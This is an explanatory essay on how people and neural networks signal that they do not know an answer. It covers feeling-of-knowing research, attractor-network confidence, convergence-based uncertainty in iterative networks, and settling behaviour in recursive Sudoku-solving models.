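Psychologists at the University of Manitoba later measured how closely the time people take to say they do not know an answer follows familiarity. One group of students said, for each of 60 countries, whether they had probably once known its capital. Another group saw 45 of the country names and pressed a key to show whether they knew the capital. When more of the first group thought they had once known a capital, students in the second group took longer to say they did not know it (correlation 0.84). The best-fitting line rises from about 1.8 seconds for capitals that almost nobody thought they had once known to about 3.4 seconds for capitals that almost everybody did.

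Students took an average of 2.5 seconds to answer "no" and 2.6 to answer "yes", so response time was a poor guide to whether they claimed to know a capital. Among the capitals they did not know, however, it was an excellent guide to how familiar the question was. A quick response was not always a sign of knowledge, because some quick responses were "no".

### The feeling of knowing

A person who cannot recall an answer may still feel that they would recognise it. Psychologists call this the *feeling of knowing*, and Hart introduced the standard test of it in 1965. Participants try to answer general-knowledge questions. For each question they fail, they judge whether they would recognise the answer, and then take a recognition test. Their judgements predict their test performance fairly well, so people have some information about memories they cannot currently retrieve.

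One explanation is that people can inspect a stored memory directly and find that it is there even though they cannot retrieve it. The two main alternatives involve no such inspection. According to the familiarity account, which the psychologist Lynne Reder developed, people judge whether they know an answer by how familiar the question seems. In 1992, Reder and Ritter asked participants to choose quickly between retrieving the answer to an arithmetic problem and calculating it. Participants preferred retrieval when the numbers in the problem had appeared in the same positions in earlier problems, so familiar parts were enough to make the problem feel known.

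The other alternative is Koriat's accessibility account, from *How do we know that we know?* (1993), which holds that the feeling of knowing is a by-product of trying to retrieve the answer. The attempt brings up fragments, such as a first letter or a similar name, and the feeling is stronger when more comes to mind and when it comes more easily. People usually cannot tell whether a fragment is correct, so the feeling is accurate only because, for most questions, most of what comes to mind is right.

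This account predicts that people will misjudge their knowledge when a question readily brings wrong answers to mind, as "What is the capital of Australia?" brings "Sydney" to mind for many people. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested the prediction by classifying general-knowledge questions by how readily they prompted any answer and by what proportion of those answers were correct. The feeling of knowing rose with the readiness of answers, whether or not people could recognise the right one. This is hard to explain if people judge what they know by inspecting the stored memory itself.

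Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that familiarity and accessibility both contribute to the feeling of knowing, with familiarity acting early and accessibility acting later, only if the question is familiar enough to make the person keep searching. They varied the two separately, which is possible because a question can have familiar terms but bring few answers to mind, such as one about the current president of Yale University. Both raised the feeling of knowing, but accessibility mattered mostly when familiarity was high. This dependence appeared in delayed judgements but not in immediate ones, as one would expect if accessibility needs time to take effect.

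### Slow answers and low confidence

People are usually less confident in an answer that took them a long time to produce. The common explanation is based on *fluency*, or ease of processing. People are thought to notice that an answer came slowly and infer that the question was hard. On this view, they use their own settling time, or something close to it, as evidence.

Ackerman objects that if people inferred confidence from effort alone, time and confidence should be very strongly correlated. Typical correlations are only moderate, for example −0.42. A negative correlation could also arise if people require high confidence to give a quick answer but accept lower confidence as time passes. Time would then affect when they stop, but they would not be using it to judge how confident they are.

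Neither idea explains when people give up. Reynolds, Garton and colleagues (2020) note in *A dynamic model of deciding not to choose* that no earlier theory gave a detailed quantitative account of how long people take both to answer and to say "don't know". If a model's only stopping rule is to answer when confidence reaches a target, a person who makes no progress goes on thinking forever. In Ackerman's model, a person answers when confidence exceeds a standard that falls with time, or when a time limit runs out. They opt out whenever confidence drops below a fixed floor, whether early or late.

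In Ackerman's first experiment, participants solved word analogies, such as "chick is to hen as calf is to what?", by choosing from a list. They rated their confidence and then either submitted the answer or clicked "I don't know". A correct submission earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and opting out left the score unchanged. One sample was 42 students who worked in Hebrew, and another was 50 people recruited online who worked in English.

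| Sample and decision | Correct | Mean confidence | Mean time | Correlation of time and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, submitted | 74% | 73% | 30.1 s | −0.37 |
| Students, "I don't know" | 30% | 30% | 32.1 s | 0.10 |
| Online, submitted | 74% | 81% | 11.9 s | −0.29 |
| Online, "I don't know" | 34% | 39% | 17.3 s | 0.03 |

Participants clearly had a signal of their own ignorance and used it well. If the students had submitted the answers they withheld, they would have lost about 0.8 points on each. Time was a weak part of that signal, at least for the students, who spent only two seconds longer on the answers they withheld than on those they submitted. Among withheld answers, confidence was equally low whether people had been quick or slow, as expected if the confidence floor is fixed. The average participant opted out of only about four problems, so each person's correlation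 is very noisy, but Ackerman found the same pattern across three experiments with 596 participants. Participants had to choose an answer before they could opt out, so these times do not include the immediate refusals that Glucksberg and McCloskey studied.

In 2014, Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen tested whether decision time itself affects confidence. People watched a noisy display of moving dots and reported the direction of motion and their confidence in it with a single response. They were less confident in slower decisions, even when they were wrong. To separate the effect of time from that of accuracy, the researchers changed the display in a way that made decisions slower but no less accurate, and this also lowered confidence. They concluded that people use elapsed time as a stand-in for difficulty.

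### Confidence in an attractor network

*Confidence estimation as a stochastic process in a neurodynamical system* (Wei and Wang, 2015) gives a different account of how time and confidence become related. Its model simulates a 2009 experiment in which Kiani and Shadlen trained monkeys to judge which of two opposite directions a cloud of dots was moving in. The monkeys had to remember their decision through a delay and then look at one of two targets. On some trials a third target, the "sure target", appeared during the delay and offered a small but certain reward. The monkeys chose it more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they declined it, they were more accurate than on comparable trials where it never appeared.

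The model contains 2,048 excitatory neurons arranged in a ring, each of which responds most to one direction of motion. Neurons with similar preferences excite each other strongly, while 512 inhibitory neurons dampen the activity of the whole ring. When the dots appear, two pools of neurons, one for each target, compete through this shared inhibition. Usually one pool wins and keeps firing after the dots have gone, so the network has two attractors, one for each choice. The network can wander for a while in a region between them, where both pools fire at a similar, intermediate rate, before random fluctuations push it towards one attractor.

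The sure target excites a third pool. If the network is already close to one of the two attractors, the winning pool suppresses the third and the choice stands. If the first two pools are still firing at similar rates, the third usually wins. In one simulated trial, the first two pools were firing at 32.5 and 33.6 spikes per second when the sure target appeared, and the network chose it. Because an unsettled state is easy to displace, the network has access to its own uncertainty without a separate monitor.

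Wei and Wang define confidence as the probability that the network declines the sure target. It depends on the difference D between the firing rates of the two pools, in spikes per second. Their fitted curve is approximately

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(2.22 − 0.089 D))

The curve assigns a confidence of about 0.1 when the pools are level, 0.5 at a difference of 25 and 0.9 at a difference of 50. No neuron in the model represents a probability. Many rival models compute confidence as the odds that a choice is correct given the evidence, whereas confidence in this model measures how near the state is to an attractor. On trials without a sure target, the share of correct choices still rose steadily with the confidence the curve assigned.

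However, a network can move closer to an attractor without becoming more accurate. When Wei and Wang delayed the sure target from 575 to 925 milliseconds after the motion ended, the network chose it less often, but its accuracy hardly changed. Its confidence rose because more runs had settled by then, including runs that settled on the wrong choice. The difference between the pools was larger on average for correct choices, but in a single error it could be as large as in any correct choice.

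In another version of the task, the network answers as soon as one pool's firing passes a threshold. Confidence then falls as response time grows, as it does in people, although the model does not measure elapsed time. Weak motion slows the network and leaves the losing pool more active at the moment of choice, so D is small. When the experimenter fixes the viewing time instead, longer viewing raises confidence because the network collects more evidence. A long time therefore indicates difficulty only if the system decides when to stop. The model can explain the 2014 result of Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen without a clock only if their change to the display also narrowed the difference between the pools.

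The model also reproduces the *hard-easy effect*, a familiar pattern in which people are overconfident on very difficult tasks and underconfident on easy or moderately difficult ones. When the dots have no net motion, the network can be right only half the time, but random fluctuations still carry many runs close to an attractor, where confidence is high. In the version with a fixed viewing time, the network was overconfident when up to 6.4% of the dots moved together and underconfident when the motion was stronger. In the version where the network set its own response time, it was overconfident only at motion strengths of 0 and 1.6%. Wei and Wang attribute the effect mainly to random variation in the network's activity, so this miscalibration does not require a separate mechanism that misjudges the evidence.

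### An early familiarity check and a later cue from the search

These experiments suggest that people have two signals that they do not know an answer. The first comes from an early check of how familiar the question is, which explains the fast "don't know". If the question seems familiar enough, they search for the answer, and a slow or stalled search is the second signal.

The early check reveals more when people almost always find the things they know familiar. Suppose someone knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions, and 48 of those 50 feel familiar, but so do 20 of the 50 they cannot answer. Of the 32 questions that feel unfamiliar, they do not know the answers to 30, so a quick refusal is right 94% of the time. If only 25 of the known questions felt familiar, a quick refusal would be right just 55% of the time. People seem to allow for this. Brown, Lewis and Monk found in 1977 that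 participants were especially confident that their own name had not been on a list they had studied, presumably because they would have remembered it.

The familiarity check cannot detect ignorance about familiar subjects. In the example, 20 questions that the person cannot answer pass it. The later cue can detect some of these, such as a question about the capital of a well-known country when the name never quite comes to mind, but it cannot detect a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In Ackerman's earlier work, people opted out of about 25% of a set of difficult word puzzles, and 55% of the solutions they submitted were right. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems suggest an obvious but wrong answer, they opted out of only 7%, although their success rate was about 35%.

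A Hopfield network has counterparts of both signals. The energy of an input before any update is the familiarity check, and settling time is the later cue. Neither signal detects an equal mixture of three stored patterns, because its energy is closer to a memory's than to a random state's and it settles immediately.

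## Convergence speed as an error estimate in networks that refine their predictions

Many networks that label images or predict physical quantities make a rough prediction, then improve it over several rounds by taking it back in as an extra input. Unlike a Hopfield network, they have no stored patterns to return to and must work out answers for new inputs, such as the course of the roads in a new aerial photograph. In *Enabling Uncertainty Estimation in Iterative Neural Networks*, Durasov, Oner and colleagues (2024) proposed judging how far to trust each answer by how fast the successive predictions converge.

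### Feeding the output back in

In each round, the network f receives the input x and its own previous output:

y_i = f(x, y_{i−1})

The first round starts from a blank output y_0, usually all zeros, and the output of round N is the answer. The prediction is thus the network's state, and each round is one update. During training, Durasov and colleagues penalise the error of every output in the sequence as well as the last, so on familiar inputs the outputs of all rounds become nearly the same. Their measure of uncertainty is the variance of the sequence:

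U = Var(y_1, …, y_N)

The method computes convergence speed for each pixel of an image, or each point on a three-dimensional shape, and averages the values when a single number is needed. The network needs no changes or extra training because it already produces the successive predictions used to measure that speed.

Variance is only a proxy for settling time, and it can be higher for a network that has settled than for one that has not. Suppose one network gives 4, 10 and 10 in three rounds, and another gives 9, 10 and 11. Only the first has stopped moving, yet its variance is 8, while the second's is 0.67. Variance measures how spread out the answers are across all rounds, so one large early correction can raise it more than a slow drift that is still going on.

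### Tracing roads in aerial images

In the first test, the network estimated how far each pixel of an aerial image was from the nearest road, using three rounds. In one example, trees hide a stretch of road. The network's final output shows the road, but the variance across its three outputs is high there.

Durasov and colleagues compared the method with two standard ones. A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks, here five, trained separately from different random starting weights. Disagreement between them indicates uncertainty. *Dropout sampling* runs a single network several times with random units switched off each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

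The two datasets were RoadTracer, with images of forty cities, and Massachusetts, which includes rural areas. The first two columns of the table show how strongly each method's uncertainty correlated with its error, averaged over 512-by-512-pixel squares. The third shows how well the uncertainty of a network trained on RoadTracer separated Massachusetts images from RoadTracer ones. The last shows how much computation a prediction took relative to one ordinary network.

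| Method | Correlation with error, RoadTracer | Correlation with error, Massachusetts | AUROC for unfamiliar images | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | 0.597 | 0.325 | 0.61 | 5 |
| Five ordinary networks | 0.794 | 0.764 | 0.67 | 5 |
| One iterative network | 0.747 | 0.875 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| Five iterative networks | 0.792 | 0.765 | 0.68 | 13.5 |

The iterative network's uncertainty correlated with its errors more strongly than the ordinary ensemble's did on Massachusetts and less strongly on RoadTracer, with about half the computation. But each correlation is measured against the method's own errors, and these differ because the iterative network is more accurate. On RoadTracer, the overlap between predicted and true roads was 69% for the iterative network and 61% for the ordinary ensemble. An ensemble of five iterative networks is a fairer comparison, since it is about as accurate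 as a single one. Disagreement among its members predicted errors somewhat better than convergence did on RoadTracer and clearly worse on Massachusetts, with five times the computation.

Neither convergence nor disagreement identified unfamiliar images well. An AUROC of 0.67 means that when a familiar square is compared with an unfamiliar one, the familiar square has the higher uncertainty about one time in three. The weak detection may be partly because roads in Massachusetts look like roads elsewhere. A signal of error should stay low when the network is right, even if the image comes from an unfamiliar dataset.

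Durasov and colleagues also report lower calibration errors for their method than for either rival. But several of the reported values are above 1, which is impossible on the usual scale, so they show at most which method did better.

### Wings, cars and compressors

The second test used networks that replace slow airflow simulations, predicting the lift-to-drag ratio of airfoils (wing cross-sections) and the drag of car bodies. Of 1,500 shapes of each kind, the researchers trained the networks on 1,000 and treated the 200 best-performing shapes as unfamiliar. Convergence speed separated unfamiliar from familiar shapes with an AUROC of 0.87 for airfoils and 0.86 for cars. The ensemble reached 0.88 and 0.90, and dropout sampling reached 0.84 and 0.73.

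In this test, Durasov and colleagues also measured settling time directly by counting the rounds the predictions took to converge. Unfamiliar shapes took significantly more rounds than familiar ones. The predictions for one familiar airfoil quickly reached a value very close to the correct one, while those for an unfamiliar airfoil converged slowly to a wrong value.

They then used the signal to search for better shapes. Starting with 100 simulated airfoils, the program ranked the untested ones by predicted performance plus three times the uncertainty, so that it would also explore shapes with uncertain predictions. It picked ten, adjusted them slightly, simulated them, retrained the network and repeated the process. The search found better airfoils with the iterative network than with the ensemble. The search program used the variance of the network's outputs, but the network itself did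 not use it to change its answer.

In *C(NN)FD*, Bruni, Maleki and Krishnababu (2025) applied the method to the compressors of industrial gas turbines. Their network starts from the airflow through a reference design instead of a blank output. The variance was high in the wakes behind the blades, where the largest errors were, and close to stall, where the flow is hard to predict. But for some designs the variance seemed too low for the size of the error in overall quantities, so a network can converge on a wrong total even when its uncertainty map marks the difficult regions correctly.

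### Does each update climb towards a more probable answer?

Durasov and colleagues explain the link between convergence and accuracy with an equation:

y_{i+1} − y_i ∝ ∂ log p(y_i | x) / ∂y_i

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model predicts y for the input x. In the equation, each update moves the prediction uphill on the logarithm of this probability, by a distance that depends on the slope. If the input is familiar and the training data were clean, the probability has a sharp peak, and the prediction reaches it in a few steps. Noisy data make the peak broader and the climb slower. An unfamiliar input is expected to produce a flatter distribution and somewhat random behaviour.

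A flat distribution, however, has hardly any slope, so the steps should be tiny and the network should look as if it had converged. Suppose the distribution is a bell curve centred on 10 with standard deviation s, and each update moves the prediction by half the slope, which is (10 − y)/s². With s = 1, a prediction that starts at 0 moves to 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and the variance of those three predictions is 2.4. With s = 3, it moves to 0.56, 1.08 and 1.58, and the variance is only 0.17. The broader distribution leaves the prediction much further from the peak but produces a far smaller variance, so the equation, taken literally, implies that the variance over three rounds will wrongly indicate a smaller error.

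The equation comes from work on auto-encoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, often from a noisy copy. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that the network's correction follows the slope of the log probability when the noise is small. They noted that this contradicts an earlier interpretation, which treated the size of the correction as an energy. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) explains that the slope is zero at the valleys of the probability as well as at its peaks, so a small correction does not imply a probable input.

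*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that a model trained on small pictures of clothing gave steep slopes for colour photographs, as it should, but gave slopes about as gentle as those for clothing when shown handwritten digits, which were just as foreign to it. Durasov and colleagues tested the opposite direction, with digits as the familiar images and clothing as the unfamiliar ones, so it is unknown whether their signal would also fail in the harder direction, from clothing to digits. In their test, the signal reached an AUROC of 0.985 with one type of network and 0.90 with another.

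In the experiments, unfamiliar inputs produced larger steps than the tiny ones that a flat distribution implies. In the simplest experiment, a small network learned a wavy curve from points between 0 and 1 and then ran for five rounds. The five outputs were almost identical within that range but oscillated strongly outside it, in a way that depended on the network's random starting weights and the type of unit. Training had forced the rounds to agree only on familiar inputs.

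This suggests a simpler explanation, which the same group had given for a two-round version of the method. *ZigZag* (Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to give the right answer both when its second input is blank and when that input is the right answer. In use, the network's own first answer becomes the second input in the second round. If that answer is wrong, the combination of question and answer is one that never occurred in training, so the network's output is likely to be erratic. This explanation does not require the first answer to lie on a slope.

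On this explanation, the signal is not guaranteed, because it depends on how the network behaves where training did not constrain it. A network that ignored its previous output, or simply copied it, would repeat the same answer in every round, right or wrong, with a variance of zero. The loss that Durasov and colleagues use does not rule out a network that ignores its previous output, and such a network could in principle fit the training data well. Their experiments showed that their networks did not behave this way, but anyone who trains a new one has to check again.

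Training a network to be stable increases the danger. In *IT³*, Durasov, Shocher and colleagues (2024) briefly retrain a network on each unfamiliar input so that its first two answers agree more closely. This improved its predictions on several kinds of altered data. They warn that the simplest way of doing this can pull the second answer towards a wrong first one, or make the network just copy its first answer, so they compute the second answer with a frozen copy of the original network. Agreement after such retraining is still weaker evidence of a right answer than agreement before it, because the retraining produced the agreement.

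### Noise and ignorance both slow convergence

Durasov and colleagues illustrate the two sources of uncertainty with a network trained on points from a wave between 1 and 6, with more noise towards the right. The outputs converge quickly at 2, where the data are clean, and slowly at 5, where they are noisy. At −2 and 7, outside the data, convergence is slow or erratic. Someone who sees only slow convergence therefore cannot tell whether more training data would help.

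*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) works out when feeding a model's answer back to it can separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to ignorance. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common inputs whose true averages are 10 and 14, and measurements of each have a noise variance of 1. A well-calibrated model then predicts an average of 12 with a total variance of 5. Noise accounts for 1 of this, and the other 4 comes from treating the two inputs as one, which is ignorance that better training could remove.

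We can now train the model to predict two independent measurements of the same input, the second after seeing the first. The noise in one measurement is independent of the noise in the other, but both measurements will be high if the input is really the second possible input. The covariance of the two predictions is therefore 4, exactly the part of the variance due to ignorance. If the training data contain only one measurement per input, the model has to use it twice. The two values are then identical, including the noise, so the covariance is 5. Foglia and colleagues prove that, in general, the fed-back answer reveals only the total uncertainty when there is one label per input.

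They confirmed this on an artificial curve whose noise was greatest in the middle. A network trained on pairs of measurements gave a high signal only outside the training range, whereas the signal from one trained on single measurements peaked in the middle. In a wind tunnel, where repeated measurements are routine, they trained a network on four air speeds and tested it on a slower one, and the signal rose more than tenfold. However, the proofs assume a calibrated model, so they give no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs.

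The theory covers two rounds, but the road networks also learn from one label per image and probably have the same limitation. A blurred or mislabelled road could slow their convergence, and so could an unfamiliar landscape. The airfoil and car networks, however, learn from a simulator that gives the same result every time. Their labels have no noise, so slow convergence reflects something the network has failed to learn.

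### Reaction times in a model of vision

People tend to answer difficult questions more slowly, and researchers have asked whether the same images slow down both people and iterative networks. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) built a network loosely based on the visual cortex. It updates a hidden state, typically 40 times in training, and a separate *readout* turns the state into an answer. During training, they penalised updates that did not bring nearby states closer together, which pushes the hidden state towards a fixed point.

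The readout gives an amount of evidence for each possible answer. Each amount starts at 1, and the uncertainty ε is the number of possible answers divided by the total evidence. For a yes-or-no question, evidence of 1 and 1 gives an uncertainty of 1, and evidence of 17 and 3 gives 0.1. Evidence of 10 and 10 would also give 0.1, even though it favours neither answer. Training discourages this by penalising evidence for wrong answers, but the formula measures only a lack of evidence, not conflict within it.

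The area under the uncertainty curve, ξ = ∫ε dt, substitutes for reaction time. It is large when the network stays uncertain for a long time. Goetschalckx and colleagues compared ξ with human data on four tasks, without using any human reaction times in training.

- Are two dots on the same object? The network was 98% accurate, and ξ correlated with human reaction times at 0.31 when the answer was yes.
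- Which of two baskets will a ball fall into after bouncing off a set of planks? Accuracy was 84% and the correlation was again 0.31.
- Does a path connect two points in a maze? Accuracy was 99%, and ξ correlated with the length of the path at 0.84. People also take longer over longer mazes.
- Is a scene natural or man-made? Accuracy was 73% on the images that people had seen, and the correlation with their reaction times was 0.19.

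A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in human reaction times, so the agreement is weak. The maze result matters more to whether a system can know that it does not know an answer. The network solved almost every maze correctly but took much longer on those with long paths, because activity had to spread along the path from the marked points. A rule that withheld slow answers would therefore have rejected correct ones.

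Two papers from 2026 found similar links elsewhere. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* reports that the layer at which a vision model reaches its solution correlates with human reaction time at 0.80 when averaged over groups of trials. The link remained significant after the researchers controlled for the model's confidence (partial correlation 0.16), and they conclude that the layer reflects something other than overall difficulty. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, the time a model spent on photographs still correlated with human reaction times (0.15) among the 60% that people classified fastest.

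Goetschalckx and colleagues also made 76 images for the dot task. In half of them, a second object hid the part of the picture that would have shown whether the dots belonged together. On many of these, the network's uncertainty stayed high to the end. Training pushes the hidden state to stop changing, but nothing requires the readout to be certain when it does. The hidden state can therefore settle while the network still has no answer, and someone who watched only the hidden state would mistake this for success.

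The area ξ cannot separate that case from slow success either. If one network's uncertainty is 1 for 30 updates and then 0.1 for the last 10, its area is 31. If another network's uncertainty stays at 0.8 for all 40 updates, its area is 32. Only the uncertainty at the end shows that the first network has found an answer and the second has not.

### Turning settling time into a probability

To turn a count of updates into a confidence, someone has to check how often answers with that count are right. In the following invented example, an engineer runs a network on 1,000 items with known answers, groups them by settling time and counts the correct answers in each group. "Never" means the network was still changing when it reached the maximum number of updates.

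| Settling | Items | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Slow | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Never | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 848 | 84.8% |

For a new item that settles quickly, the network can now report a confidence of 95%. Estimates for the smaller groups are rougher. The "never" group has only 80 items, so its true rate could easily be from 11% to 29%, while the rate for "quick" is accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points. The AUROC of the three groups is 0.83.

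The groups in the table can also be used for *selective answering*, in which the system answers some items and withholds answers to the rest. If it answers everything, its error rate is 15.2%. If it answers only the items that settle quickly, its error rate falls to 5% and its *coverage*, the share of items it answers, is 80%. If it also answers the slow group, its error rate is 9.6% and its coverage is 92%.

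The best rule depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and not answering scores zero, the system should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, which includes the slow group. If a wrong answer loses four points, its confidence has to be above 80%, and only the quick group qualifies.

Withholding 200 items removes 112 of the 152 errors, but also 88 correct answers. The system settled quickly on the other 40 errors. A stricter limit on settling time might remove some of them, but it can't remove those that settle as fast as the easiest correct answers without withholding every answer.

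### Why the table fails when the inputs change

The 95% in the table depends on both the network and the 1,000 items. The settling limit applies to only one network, because the number of updates needed to reach a fixed point depends on how strongly the network contracts as well as on the difficulty of the input (*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, 2026). Retraining can change the contraction, and the engineer then has to make a new table.

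The same network can also meet different inputs. In the example, 89.6% of the right answers settled quickly, and so did 26.3% of the wrong ones. Suppose both rates stay the same, but the new inputs are so much harder that the network gets only 40% of them right. The share of quick answers that are right is then

0.896 × 0.4 / (0.896 × 0.4 + 0.263 × 0.6) = 0.69

The system still reports 95% confidence, but 31% of the answers it gives are now wrong, up from 5%. If the slow and "never" rates are also unchanged, settling time ranks right answers above wrong ones as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.83. Only the calibration has failed, and recalibrating on a new set of marked answers would fix it.

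An engineer can at least notice this change without knowing any of the answers, because the share of items that settle quickly drops from 80% to 52%. It would be worse if the new inputs also made wrong answers settle as quickly as right ones. Only 40% of quick answers would then be right, the same share as among the rest, and no new table could make settling time useful. About 90% of the items would settle quickly, so the network would seem to be doing better than it did on the original 1,000.

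## Puzzle-solving networks that keep moving until they have the answer

When a network predicts a road map or drag value, its accuracy is a matter of degree, so tests compare convergence with the size of the error, but a Sudoku answer is either right or wrong. The solver has to fill a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3 × 3 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. A proper puzzle has exactly one solution, so researchers can identify the step at which a network first has the answer and see how its state moves before and after. Anyone can check the grid against the rules without using settling time, and this check gives researchers a certain verdict to compare settling time with.

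### One small network, applied many times

A *recursive reasoner* is a small iterative network built for such puzzles, with a readout that turns its hidden state into a complete grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the best-known example, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has only two layers and 5 to 7 million weights.

TRM has an answer state and a reasoning state. In each cycle, the network updates the reasoning state six times, using the puzzle and both current states. It then updates the answer state once. Three cycles make one *step*, so a step applies the network 21 times. The readout uses the answer state to pick the highest-scoring digit for each cell. TRM normally stops after 16 steps.

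During training, a program compares the network's grid with the solution after every step and carries the network's state over to the next step. The network therefore has to produce the right grid whether or not its state already contains it. This rewards it for keeping a right answer and changing a wrong one, which may be why its movement indicates whether it has found the answer.

However, nothing forces the state to stop changing. The training method for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), an older recursive reasoner, assumed that the state reaches a fixed point, but Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM's residuals stayed well above zero. TRM's training does not need this assumption.

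Repeating the same layers makes a large difference to accuracy. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained an ordinary network with 42 separate layers on Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of very hard puzzles. It solved 2.6% of the test puzzles. Reusing two layers 21 times raised this to 32.6%, and a TRM-type model reached 84.8%.

### Running past the usual limit

A wrong grid after 16 steps could mean that TRM has failed or that it needs more time. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this by letting trained TRMs run for 512 steps, with nothing else changed, on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The puzzles came from a list of the hardest ones that players had collected on an online forum.

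The two main networks differ in how information passes between cells. In the attention network, each cell weighs the others according to their current content, while in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) network these weights are fixed after training. A second attention network, trained separately, served as a check. The last column of the table shows how far the reasoning state typically moved in step 16, as a fraction of its size, on puzzles the network had solved by then and on those it had not.

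| Network | Solved by step 16 | Solved by step 512 | Step-16 failures solved later | Movement, solved / unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 59.2% | 87.5% | 69.4% | 0.025 / 0.761 |
| MLP | 74.4% | 91.9% | 68.4% | 0.018 / 0.536 |
| Second attention | 52.1% | 72.6% | 43.0% | 0.069 / 0.708 |

In the two main networks, more than two-thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished computations. The share was well under half in the second attention network, so it depends on the training run as well as the design.

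The attention network found half of its late solutions by step 62, but a quarter took more than 130 steps. It lost the solution to only 16 of the 875 puzzles it solved, and recovered all 16 by step 512. The MLP network never lost any of its 919 solutions.

Extra steps also help a recursive reasoner with a single state, so late solving does not require TRM's two-part state. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained a single-state model that solved 91.2% of Sudoku-Extreme after 16 steps and 96.7% after 64.

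### Movement before and after the solution

Krishna and colleagues measured movement as the distance the state travels in one step, divided by the size of the state. This is a relative version of the residual. They sorted the puzzles into those solved by step 16, those solved later and those still unsolved at step 512.

At step 16, the attention network's reasoning state typically moved by 0.025 on puzzles it had already solved and by 0.763 on those it would solve later. By step 512, movement on the second group had fallen to the same low level as on the first, but the state was still moving strongly on puzzles the network never solved.

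When the researchers lined up the runs by the step at which each puzzle was first solved, movement was roughly constant before that step, jumped at it, and then fell to less than a tenth of the peak. For the late solutions, the answer state's typical movement rose from 0.238 one step earlier to 0.878 at the solving step. In 99.3% of these runs, the move at the solving step was the answer state's largest up to that point. Changing digits does not explain the jump, because many earlier steps also changed digits in the grid but moved the answer state much less.

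The recursive networks' reasoning states did not slow down as they approached a solution, unlike a state whose distance from an attractor shrinks by a constant factor at each step. In the MLP network, the state moved almost as much in the last eight steps before the solution as in the eight before those (the difference was 0.006). Movement can therefore be used to detect that the network has found the answer, but not to predict that it is about to.

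### Unfinished and unsolvable puzzles look alike

The attention network's movement at step 16 distinguished solved puzzles from unsolved ones fairly well, but the puzzles it would solve later looked much like those it would never solve. Strong movement therefore indicates that the network does not have the answer yet, but reveals little about whether more steps would help. Similarly, someone trying to remember a name may be sure that it has not come to mind but unsure whether it will.

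The number of steps already taken is some evidence of whether the attention network will solve a puzzle, because its chance of success falls slowly as the search goes on. By step 512, it had solved 69% of the 408 puzzles that were unsolved at step 16, and 63% of the 340 that were unsolved at step 32. The typical times of the late solutions suggest that this share was about 53% for puzzles unsolved at step 62 and 36% for those unsolved at step 130. Giving up at step 130 would abandon about 70 puzzles that the network could have solved. Some of the 125 puzzles still unsolved at step 512 might also be solved in a longer run.

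The dataset's difficulty ratings do not explain why the networks took longer on some puzzles and never solved others. Each rating is the number of times a conventional solving program has to undo a guess. The median rating was 27 for the puzzles that the attention network solved by step 16, 24 for those it solved later and 20 for those it never solved. Among solved puzzles, those with higher ratings tended to be solved slightly earlier (correlation −0.10), and the MLP network showed nearly the same pattern.

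Difficulty may still affect settling time. All 1,000 puzzles came from a list of very hard ones, so easier puzzles were left out. On 100 easier puzzles, both networks found every solution within 16 steps, and the MLP network solved 66 of them in the first step. The ratings also measure difficulty for a program that works by trial and error, and different puzzles may be hard for a neural network.

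A network that fails to solve a puzzle may still have partial information about the solution. In another evaluation of the second attention network, Krishna and colleagues kept the four highest-scoring digits for each blank cell and had a search program look for a valid grid using only those digits in the blanks. The program solved 223 of the 469 puzzles that the network's readout had got wrong. It can solve every puzzle without the network when allowed all nine digits, so this result does not show that the network was close to a solution. But in each of those 223 puzzles, the network's top four digits for every blank included the right one, which the wrong grid did not reveal.

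### Stable in the direction of travel

A state that is hardly moving might still drift away if disturbed. To test for this, Krishna and colleagues calculated the *gain*, the factor by which one step stretches or shrinks a tiny displacement of the state. With a gain of 0.25, a displacement of 1 becomes 0.25 after one step. The gain depends on the direction of the displacement, and TRM's state consists of almost 100,000 numbers, so there are very many possible directions. The researchers compared the direction in which the network was already moving with the direction of largest gain. The table gives typical values for the attention network.

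| Puzzles | Gain along the path, step 16 | Gain along the path, step 512 | Largest gain, step 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by step 16 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 26.8 |
| Solved later | 2.28 | 0.31 | 26.9 |
| Never solved | 3.44 | 2.09 | 316.9 |

At step 512, each move on a solved puzzle was only about a quarter to a third as long as the one before, so the state was coming to rest. On unsolved puzzles, the gain along the path was still above 1, meaning that a tiny displacement in that direction would grow. The actual moves were too large for this calculation to apply, so they did not necessarily keep growing.

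The path gain at step 16 was somewhat lower for puzzles that the network later solved than for those it never solved, but this is only weak evidence of a difference between the two groups. The gain was below 1 for 24% of the first group and 12% of the second, and the researchers examined only 50 puzzles in each.

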